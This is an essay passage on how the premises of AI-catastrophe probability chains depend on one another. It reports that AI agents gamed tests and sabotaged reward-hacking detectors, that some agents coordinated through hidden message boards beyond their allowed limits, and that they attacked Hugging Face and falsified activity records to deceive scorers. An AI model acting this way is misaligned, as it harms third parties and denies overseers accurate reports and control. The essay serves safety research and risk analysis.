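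About ten people who reviewed Carlsmith's report also gave their own probabilities for his premises. In 2023 a contributor to an online forum calculated the correlation between these probabilities for each pair of premises. For most pairs, reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the other a high probability too. The contributor put very little weight on this result because the sample was tiny and the correlations were not independent.

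The forum contributor uses the table to illustrate a larger argument that the multiple-stage fallacy comes mainly from underestimating the dependence between the stages, and much less from leaving out routes. A few general beliefs may shape a person's answers to several questions. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in ability may think both that AI will be hard to make safe and that it could quickly overpower people. If AI turned out to be hard to make safe, a sceptic should become more open to that whole way of thinking, including its predictions about takeover. The contributor compares this to an investor who loses money on three unrelated shares in three days. The investor may have had a separate reason for each trade, but should hesitate before betting against the market on the fourth day.

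This is a good reason to expect people to adjust too little when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. But correlation between people's estimates is different from dependence between events. Ann and Ben's estimates for the two premises are perfectly correlated, yet each may believe that the premises are unrelated. And ten reviewers who gave identical figures would show no correlation, even if they all believed that the premises are either both true or both false.

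The premises are connected for someone who doesn't know whether to believe Ann or Ben. If the first premise comes true, Ann looks much more likely to be right, which makes the second premise more likely too, as in the example of the hard and easy worlds. This works only if being right about the first premise is a sign of being right about the second, which it may not be, because Ann may be an excellent judge of computer engineering and know nothing about politics.

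The claim that omitted routes matter less is harder to accept in general. The forum contributor argues that if AI takes over, most of Carlsmith's premises will probably have been true. That is plausible for a takeover by power-seeking AI, though the contributor makes an exception for cases where people lose control to a large network of individually well-behaved systems. The argument is much weaker for catastrophe in general, which could also happen because of a single irreversible act or because people fail to fix a passive system. In the two-world example, omitted routes accounted for more than a third of the shortfall.

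### How uncertainty turned 19 per cent into 1.6

Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, used a similar chain in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* to argue that the risk is probably lower than most people in the field think. He wrote it for a contest run by the charitable Future Fund, which had said that a risk estimate as low as 3 per cent would greatly change its plans. He adapted Carlsmith's premises into a six-stage chain that begins once AGI exists, and 42 people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each stage.

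Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 per cent chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. When Bates asked for the same probability directly, the average was 23.2 per cent. Among the 14 self-described experts, the product was 29.6 per cent and the direct estimate was 39.1 per cent. Nearly all of the difference between the experts and the whole group came from the stage at which AI grows powerful enough to disempower humanity. The superforecasters also disagreed most with Carlsmith about this stage.

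Bates's headline figure of 1.6 per cent comes from the same survey. He had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six stages, and multiply the six answers. He repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were risks below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or more. The 1.6 per cent is the *geometric mean* of all the results. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so a very small number lowers it much more than it lowers an ordinary average.

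Ann and Ben can show how this works with three stages. Ann gives every stage 90 per cent, Ben gives every stage 10 per cent, and a computer picks one of them at random for each stage. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Answers picked | Number of combinations | Risk if all three stages must happen | Risk if any one stage is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of Ben's | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
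| Two of Ben's and one of Ann's | 3 | 0.9% | 91.9% |
| One of Ben's and two of Ann's | 3 | 8.1% | 99.1% |
| Three of Ann's | 1 | 72.9% | 99.9% |

If all three stages must happen, half of the eight combinations have a risk below 1 per cent. The geometric mean of all eight risks is 2.7 per cent, but the ordinary average is 12.5 per cent, the same as the product of the average answers (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Someone who considers the eight combinations equally likely should therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 12.5 per cent, most of which comes from the one very dangerous combination. Uncertainty about the answers spreads out the possible risks but doesn't lower the overall probability.

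The same applies to Bates's survey. He puts the ordinary average of his simulations at perhaps 15 per cent, close to the 18.7 per cent he started with. He accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6 per cent is fair betting odds, and prefers to emphasise that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. That is useful for planning, since a government might prepare differently for a small chance of very high risk than for a moderate risk that everyone agrees on. But it doesn't make the probability of catastrophe 1.6 per cent. It also doesn't mean that half of all possible worlds are safe, because Bates sampled people's opinions, which could all be wrong in the same direction.

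The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on a conjunctive model, since both columns use the same survey answers. When every stage has to happen, one low answer makes the whole chain unlikely, however high the others are. If any one stage is enough, one high answer makes catastrophe likely, and half of the combinations have a risk above 99 per cent. Bates acknowledges that his result holds only under quite specific assumptions about structure. He tested a shorter chain with four stages and found that the geometric mean hardly changed, but that chain also requires every stage to happen.

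One stage in Bates's chain also excludes deliberate misuse, by requiring that nobody gives the AGI a catastrophic task on purpose. Respondents gave this condition an average probability of only 62.5 per cent, and the calculation counts the other 37.5 per cent as safe because the AI would be obeying orders. This suits Bates's aim of measuring only the risk from AI that is out of control, but it makes his result a poor estimate of the total danger.

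He also warns that his method fails if the stages depend on one another. Picking a new respondent for each stage mixes the answers of optimists and pessimists, which loses any connection between one person's answers to different stages. If the computer picked either Ann or Ben and used that person's answers for all three stages, the result would be either 72.9 or 0.1 per cent. The average risk would then be 36.5 per cent, nearly three times the 12.5 per cent from the mixed answers.

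## Do the premises tend to be true together?

Even if people's estimates for the five premises rise and fall together, the premises themselves may not. To find out, we have to look at AI systems and the companies that build them. Greater capability, training that rewards gaming, and competition between developers could each make several premises more likely at once. But a visible failure gives people a reason to make repairs, which can make other premises less likely.

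### Three common causes

A model that is better at finding weaknesses in software can reach more machines, which widens its affordances. It can also get round more of the controls that people would use to stop it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory shuts down a system after noticing that it has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. In a very different one, a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, and people may struggle to remove it. Those copies give the second system both larger affordances and a better chance of resisting correction.

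However, whether resistance succeeds also depends on the defenders. Carlsmith expects future defenders to have much better tools, including AI systems that behave as intended. If defences improve as fast as the models do, greater capability could widen affordances without making resistance more successful. Greater capability also doesn't seem to make gaming more frequent. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and it concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. But it warns that a more capable model could do more damage while cheating at the same rate.

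Training is the second common cause. When a model earns a high score by cheating, training strengthens whatever led it to cheat. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its program had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

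OpenAI later found that cheating and this kind of unauthorised probing had both increased during training runs that contributed to one of its research models. The same rewards can therefore encourage gaming, train a model to extend its own access, and make both behaviours harder to remove.

The third common cause is competition. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Many people would be tempted to give the chimpanzees more influence, even if they knew the risks, and those who refused would lose to rivals who accepted. Similarly, competition could lead companies to let AI systems take a wide range of actions, test them too little, and hesitate to withdraw them when something goes wrong.

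AISI adds that outside evaluators may come under pressure to work quickly, just when cheating means they need more time to check their results. These arguments are plausible but are weaker evidence than OpenAI's training records. Neither Carlsmith nor AISI measures how much testing a developer gives up when a rival moves ahead.

### Does gaming spread to other behaviour?

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) provides the strongest experimental evidence that gaming can make other premises true as well. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, where those methods would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded.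 For example, before about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

In one test directly relevant to correction-resistance, the researchers asked the model to help write a program to detect reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. A worse detector would make it harder for people to find and correct the cheating.

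Another result concerns goal persistence. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. Its earlier training had rewarded only gaming, yet it produced some resistance to correction and a flaw that safety training didn't fully fix.

A one-line change to the training instructions removed most of the link. The researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that a model cheating against its instructions learns to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, but a model with permission does not. Developers can therefore partly change the dependence between gaming and the other premises.

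The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has these effects, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks on which those methods would work. Anthropic also didn't consider the resulting models dangerous, since their bad behaviour was still easy to detect.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from much milder training data in *School of Reward Hacks*. They trained several models on about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a crude scoring rule. The models then gamed new tasks and tended to choose less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown.

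This is weaker evidence about real training than Anthropic's experiment, because the models learned by imitating examples rather than by discovering that cheating was rewarded. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask for tests with more realistic tasks and training methods. A model that writes about avoiding shutdown in a conversation may also be unable to avoid it, so the result is much stronger evidence that models would try to resist shutdown than that they would succeed.

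Neither experiment shows whether a model is pursuing reward as a goal or has picked up a set of bad habits. The difference matters for goal persistence because developers might be able to remove the habits one at a time, while a model that pursues reward would look for a new way to get it after each fix. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to tell the two apart.

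*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why it is difficult to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader likes a certain style of code, and the model starts to write in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. The solution is to train the model on invented documents that convince it the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, and then see whose preference it follows.

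Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often, which suggests that reinforcement learning can turn scattered gaming into something more like a goal. But this evidence comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that making the training tasks more varied, without using more computing power, will favour strategies that work across many tasks. For example, working out what the grader will reward is useful in both programming and customer service exercises, while a trick for fooling one programming test is useless in customer service. If the prediction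 is right, broader training could make gaming more persistent, even if it also makes each trick less common. Højmark and colleagues' result is compatible with this prediction but doesn't test the effect of variety.

A model that seeks reward does not necessarily resist correction. While developers control the grader, they can change what earns reward, so the model has a reason to cooperate. It has a reason to resist only if correction would reduce its reward or if it can take control of the grader. The link between persistence and resistance is therefore weaker than the link between gaming and persistence.

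### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each task asked an AI agent to break into a practice target through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

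In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstruct what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

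The agents attacked Hugging Face to game the test. They had already worked out the hidden strings without breaking into their targets, but they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer that came from cheating. So they went looking for information about the scorer, which they hoped to find on Hugging Face's systems. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as one of their reasons. In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

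Here gaming came with large affordances, at least by the standards of software. The agents reached the open internet, ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data, but they were nowhere near having global effects.

Some of the behavior also persisted. OpenAI found that the experimental model had learned during training to cheat, probe its surroundings, and occasionally communicate through improvised channels. It did all three again during the test. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal service on which earlier agents had built a message board, and this erased their messages. Two days later, new agents were using another board. But OpenAI soon shut the model down, so we don't know whether retraining would have removed these habits.

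People failed to fix the problem for about two months. By late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. OpenAI repaired that weakness and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, though its incident managers had not understood how important the message board was. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

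The evidence that agents resist correction is mixed. Agents got round security controls and researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, all of them small experiments. Falsified records could hinder correction, since people need accurate ones to find a fault. But the agents' written reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated scorer or getting past security software, and very rarely about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents merely noted that their credentials had stopped working, and one told the others.

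Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own task, because the results might help the rest. That is poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation. It also doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent was seeking only its own reward, although several of the volunteers had concluded that they had already lost their own chance of a good score. A group may still be hard to correct even if its members will sacrifice themselves. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal service by using material that agents from earlier, finished runs had left behind.

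The agents did nothing irreversible that matters for this argument. Nobody can undo the copying of private data, but Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials and OpenAI could rebuild its machines. One agent found that it could restart or delete some of Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, on ethical grounds, but it continued with other parts of the attack. Most agents' doubts had even less effect. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

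Gaming, considerable affordances, persistent habits and a temporary failure to fix them therefore occurred together, with traces of resistance to correction. But we can't infer from one incident how often this happens, especially one that people investigated because so much had gone wrong. To measure how much the premises depend on one another, researchers would have to count all the tests in which models gamed the score, including those in which nothing else followed.

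A case from AISI ended better, with no damage. The institute accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure. The two models gamed their tests in much the same way, but stronger security gave the model at AISI far smaller affordances.

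Preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident also give some support to the idea that developers can break the links between premises. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that accompany its public coding product, their tendency to attack computer systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. Anthropic's one-line change had a similar effect, although it applied during training rather than when the model was in use.

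Wijk and colleagues could not read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This casts more doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people than on the basic sequence of events, which OpenAI's own investigation supports.

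### When failures lead to repairs

Gaming can also make a later premise less likely. If people see a system misbehave, they may repair it, restrict it or stop building others like it. Carlsmith calls such early failures "warning shots", and thinks a serious one could lead to recalls, laws and agreements, all forms of what he calls corrective feedback. He points out that people have sometimes held back from tempting technologies, such as human cloning. He also says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further by 2021 than they did.

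If Carlsmith is right, people are more likely to fix a problem with AI systems after a series of visible failures than after ten years without any. A forecaster who assumes that AI systems have already caused serious trouble should therefore lower the probability that people fail to fix the next problem, unless there is reason to think they won't learn from the earlier ones.

Carlsmith gives several such reasons. Recognising a problem is easier than solving it, and some repairs only hide it. METR has the same worry about penalising the cheating that a monitor catches. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings may become rarer even if the problem is getting worse. A year with few warnings could mean that the repairs worked or that the systems got better at concealment. Some systems might also behave well long after release and misbehave only when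 they have a good chance of success.

Warnings can also fail even when everybody hears them. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem has continued to grow. As with AI, many actors can contribute to the danger, and those who take precautions may take on burdens that others avoid. Carlsmith accepts that the comparison is imperfect, partly because harm from AI might happen faster and be easier to trace to its source.

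OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is a useful test of corrective feedback, because the company faced several warnings within a few months. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped all training and use of the experimental model mainly responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also halted some other training. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company separately suspended internal access to a model for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It then used those failures to design new tests.

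OpenAI stopped work again between 20 September and 1 October. According to its *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (November 2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Agents had also reached the internet in May, and a team at OpenAI had noticed, but in June agents were still using the same internal service and exchanging messages through it. By September, a failure that looks much less serious than the July attack was enough to stop work. This is good evidence that a visible disaster made OpenAI quicker to act.

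OpenAI has also changed its rules. In August the company said it was developing tools to halt evaluations quickly. By November it had a central system that could, within 35 seconds of an order, stop a training or evaluation job from producing output. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether its barriers hold. Someone must review the case for a model's safety before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

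A faster way to stop a system makes a failure to fix the problem less likely only if somebody decides to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had received an alarm and traced it to the right test, but they judged that the test could continue, so being able to halt it in 35 seconds would not have helped. The change in their willingness to stop may matter more than the new equipment.

Tighter security also does more to limit a model's affordances than to remove its habit of gaming. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also plans to change its training, but its pauses are not evidence that those changes will work. The pauses do show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay while its rivals continue. However, they were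 short, they involved only one company, and they followed an attack on a well-known victim. A slow or hidden failure might not provoke the same response.

### How much gaming varies between models

Developers can influence how much AI agents game their tasks, so gaming doesn't depend on capability alone. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan published agents' cheating rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

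The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, and even the two Google models' rates differ by a factor of nearly eight. The three models with single-figure rates are among the most capable on the market, so developers don't have to accept a high rate of cheating to build a capable model. AISI also found no clear trend between cheating and capability.

The low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect repairs that OpenAI made after July, but the tracker alone can't show this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for the older GPT-5.4, but that figure comes from AISI's tests, which used different tasks. A model may also cheat less because it detects a test, or it may cheat in ways that the testers miss. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. When AISI asked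 them about their behaviour, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

If training that rewards gaming is an important common cause, the models that cheat most should also be the most likely to sabotage repairs or keep their faults through retraining. Researchers could check this by testing the same twenty or thirty models for all three behaviors. A strong correlation would not prove that gaming causes the other two, but finding no correlation would be evidence against the idea that the premises tend to be true together.

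### The ten pairs

The five premises make ten pairs. In the table below, "positive" means that if one premise is true, the other becomes more likely, and "negative" means that the other becomes less likely. Correction-resistance includes failed attempts to resist correction.

| Pair | Likely direction | Strength of evidence | What researchers have yet to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances and irreversible act | Positive | Strong, because wider access makes more harmful acts possible | How often systems with wide access come close to such an act |
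| Affordances and correction-resistance | Positive | Moderate for getting round controls, weak for resisting shutdown | Whether wider access still helps when defences improve too |
| Affordances and goal persistence | Unclear | Weak; the goblin habit persisted with almost no affordances | Whether flaws last longer in systems with more access |
| Affordances and failed fixing | Mixed | Weak; people may depend on powerful systems but also watch them more closely | Repair times for systems with different levels of access |
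| Irreversible act and correction-resistance | Unclear | Very weak; capability could increase both, but a system that is hiding may avoid conspicuous acts | How models behave when a test offers both opportunities |
| Irreversible act and goal persistence | Positive | Weak; a lasting flaw has more chances to do harm | How the risk of a severe act grows with time |
| Irreversible act and failed fixing | Mixed | Weak; delay allows more harm, but near misses can prompt repairs | How much a near miss speeds up repair |
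| Correction-resistance and goal persistence | Positive | Moderate; both appeared in Anthropic's experiment | How often ordinary training produces both |
| Correction-resistance and failed fixing | Positive if resistance succeeds, often negative if people catch a failed attempt | Certain by definition for success, weak for failed attempts | How many attempts go unnoticed |
| Goal persistence and failed fixing | Positive | Moderate; habits that survive retraining are harder to fix | How often retraining removes a learned habit of cheating |

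Successful resistance and failed fixing overlap by definition, as in the brake-line example. So do goal persistence and failed fixing, because a flaw that survives retraining has survived one kind of repair. Counting these overlaps as further evidence that the premises tend to be true together would overstate the effect of the common causes.

The pairs that involve failed fixing are the hardest to judge, because the dependence can be positive or negative according to whether people notice the earlier problem. Suppose a bank's AI system starts falsifying its safety reports. If an auditor discovers this, the bank will probably inspect its other systems, and later faults are more likely to be fixed. If nobody discovers it, the false reports make later faults harder to find. The system has gamed its measure in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only that gaming has occurred can't tell whether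 to raise or lower the probability of failed fixing. They also need to estimate how often people notice the gaming.

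## Is it catastrophe or survival that needs many things to go a certain way?

Sceptics about AI catastrophe tend to list the things that would have to go wrong for it to happen, and multiplying their probabilities gives a small chance of catastrophe. Pessimists tend to list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, so the same calculation gives a small chance of survival.

Either catastrophe or survival can be the outcome that needs many things to go a certain way, depending on what those things are. Suppose a cellar has two pumps and a drain, any one of which could handle a storm alone. It floods only if all three fail, so flooding is a conjunction. The cellar next door has no pumps, but it has three windows at ground level and stays dry only if all three are shut. Flooding there is a disjunction, because any one open window is enough to cause it.

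Two rules of logic, known as De Morgan's laws, connect the two ways of describing each cellar:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

not (A or B or C) = (not A) and (not B) and (not C)

Anyone can turn a list of requirements for catastrophe into a list of ways to survive, or the reverse, without changing any probabilities. The hard part is to show whether any one item on a list is enough or all of them are needed. A sceptic who names four things that could save humanity has to show that each would be enough by itself, while a pessimist who names four tasks has to show that leaving any one of them undone would be fatal.

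The AND/OR structure with three routes to catastrophe is a mixture, and so is its opposite. Survival requires:

no large affordances OR [no irreversible act AND (no goal persistence OR (no successful resistance AND no other failure to fix))]

Multiplied out, this gives three ways to survive:

- AI systems never have large affordances;
- no system commits an irreversible act, and no flawed goal persists;
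- no system commits an irreversible act or successfully resists correction, and people fix every persistent flaw in time.

Of these, only the lack of affordances works like a pump.

### Soares's conditions for survival

In a 2022 essay posted as So8res, Soares describes survival as depending on several conditions that must all hold. Some of these concern the state of the world. In his view, there must be a way to use an early AGI (broadly human-level AI) to stop the world from being destroyed. A leading developer must know about this plan, accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.

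Other conditions are technical. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The rest concern the organisation that builds the system. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology or split into rival groups.

There are about fifteen conditions, depending on how one counts. If they were independent and each had an 86 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 10 per cent. Soares puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes, excluding misuse, at more than 90 per cent, but he doesn't do this calculation or give a probability for any single condition.

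He accepts that the conditions are correlated, so the probability of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He thinks the main link between them is humanity's general competence, since a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. Because he may have misjudged that competence, there is a limit to how far a longer list of conditions can lower his estimate of the chance of survival.

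A variant of the earlier two-world example shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of the fifteen conditions has a 98 per cent chance of being met, and if it isn't, each has a 60 per cent chance. The probability of survival is then 7.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the competent world. If the chance of a competent world were 50 per cent, the same fifteen conditions would give a 37 per cent probability of survival.

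Soares's main evidence for incompetence is the response to COVID-19. He says the US government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. A critic replied that the defence department, which the critic considers much more competent, would be more likely to handle a threat from AGI. The critic also thinks the government is capable of measures such as blocking exports of chip-making equipment to China. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports both sides, because its staff let a test continue after an alarm in June, but the company stopped work over a smaller failure in September.

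The same critic complained that the essay mostly states what Soares believes, with few mechanisms or counterarguments, and that readers can judge the conditions only by how plausible they sound. This is a fair criticism of the essay as an argument, but Soares calls it a toy model and wrote it mainly for people who had misunderstood his view.

Some of the conditions also seem unnecessary. Soares himself says that very good technical solutions might remove the need for good management or global coordination. *The Problem*, a later statement from MIRI, where he works, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development. A lasting halt is not on the 2022 list, but it would be another way to survive, and it would make most of the technical conditions unnecessary.

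People must notice every lethal problem in advance only if they can't recover from missing one. Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit the essay, defended the assumption that an early rogue AGI would defeat humanity. He argued that people are bad at science compared with what is possible, and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about three days of playing against itself. He calls the example a strong hint, not a proof. A program can play millions of games of Go without leaving the computer, but to take over the world it would have to deal with laboratories, power supplies and human opponents.

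### Why Soares gets 77 per cent and Carlsmith gets 5

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, had already given his own probabilities for the shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument. Their product is 77 per cent, which Soares thought was probably too low:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
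| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **4.6%** | **77%** |

Both men used the same three stages, so the number of stages can't explain this gap. Soares says the gap is large enough to imply a serious disagreement about the facts. His figure is about 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first stage, 2.7 times for the second and 4.75 times for the third, so they disagree most about what happens after people have built unsafe systems.

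Soares expects few useful warnings at that point. He thinks only a narrow range of capability would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so the first great disaster may well kill everyone. Even if there were a warning, he expects people would waste it. He described COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

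Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds but thought it unlikely because of the narrow target. They also disagree about how much time developers will have. Carlsmith expects years of work with increasingly capable systems, during which developers can learn from mistakes and restrict systems that misbehave.

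Soares also objects to the form of Carlsmith's argument. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks cautious figures for each step make the product too low. If every step gets 50 per cent, the product is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. Soares worries that Carlsmith's estimates mostly reflect this effect, but he doesn't say how much of the gap it accounts for. He also tested himself on the six-premise version and got 69 per cent, eight points below his answer for three premises, which he took as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

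Carlsmith had tried restating his premises in positive terms, as ways for things to go well. Soares replied that this doesn't help, because the restated argument still needs only one thing to go well. He proposed comparing Carlsmith's chain with one in which survival is the conjunction. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put survival at 22.5 per cent. (Soares stresses that these are not his own numbers.)

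Carlsmith answered that the result depends mainly on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold, and has a 30 per cent chance if at least one does not. The chance of survival is then 0.225 + (0.775 × 0.3) = 0.4575, or about 46 per cent, about twice the original figure. The added term covers the ways to survive without all three conditions, which the original figure leaves out, just as a single chain of steps to catastrophe leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

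He also argued that some claims are more conjunctive than others, however they are phrased. For example, the prediction that a man will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him requires several unlikely events. For less obvious cases, Carlsmith recommends looking for factors that make the premises likely to be true or false together, and adding those factors as premises. Possible factors include a very rapid increase in AI capability and a general lack of competence in society. This is good advice, but it doesn't show which things survival requires.

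### Four layers of safety

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne hold that any one of several routes would be enough for humanity to survive, but they use this structure to argue that the risk is substantial. In a reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Vredenburgh says this reverses the usual approach. Most writers assume that humanity will survive and look for ways it might not, whereas Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for what might prevent it.

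Cappelen and colleagues name four possible layers of protection:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* its goals would not prevent this, but people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

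They compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of the four layers, the probability of destruction is:

P(not T) × P(not C given not T) × P(not A given not T and not C) × P(not O given not T, not C and not A)

This is the chain rule again, and Cappelen and colleagues give five sets of estimates for it:

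| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the difference in the chance of survival, which the optimist puts at 99.99 per cent and the pessimist at 34.4 per cent, a factor of about three. If catastrophe requires several failures, people's estimates of its chance can therefore differ by a factor of thousands while their estimates of survival differ far less.

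Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, anyone who wants a lower figure must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75 per cent chance of doing so if the plateaus fail. Cappelen and colleagues consider that a strong view. But someone who gave alignment 70 per cent, and oversight 50 per cent if alignment fails, would reach 85 per cent for the two together. The probability of destruction would then be 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 per cent. The structure alone doesn't rule out that estimate, so the case for 5 per cent depends on the specific arguments against each layer.

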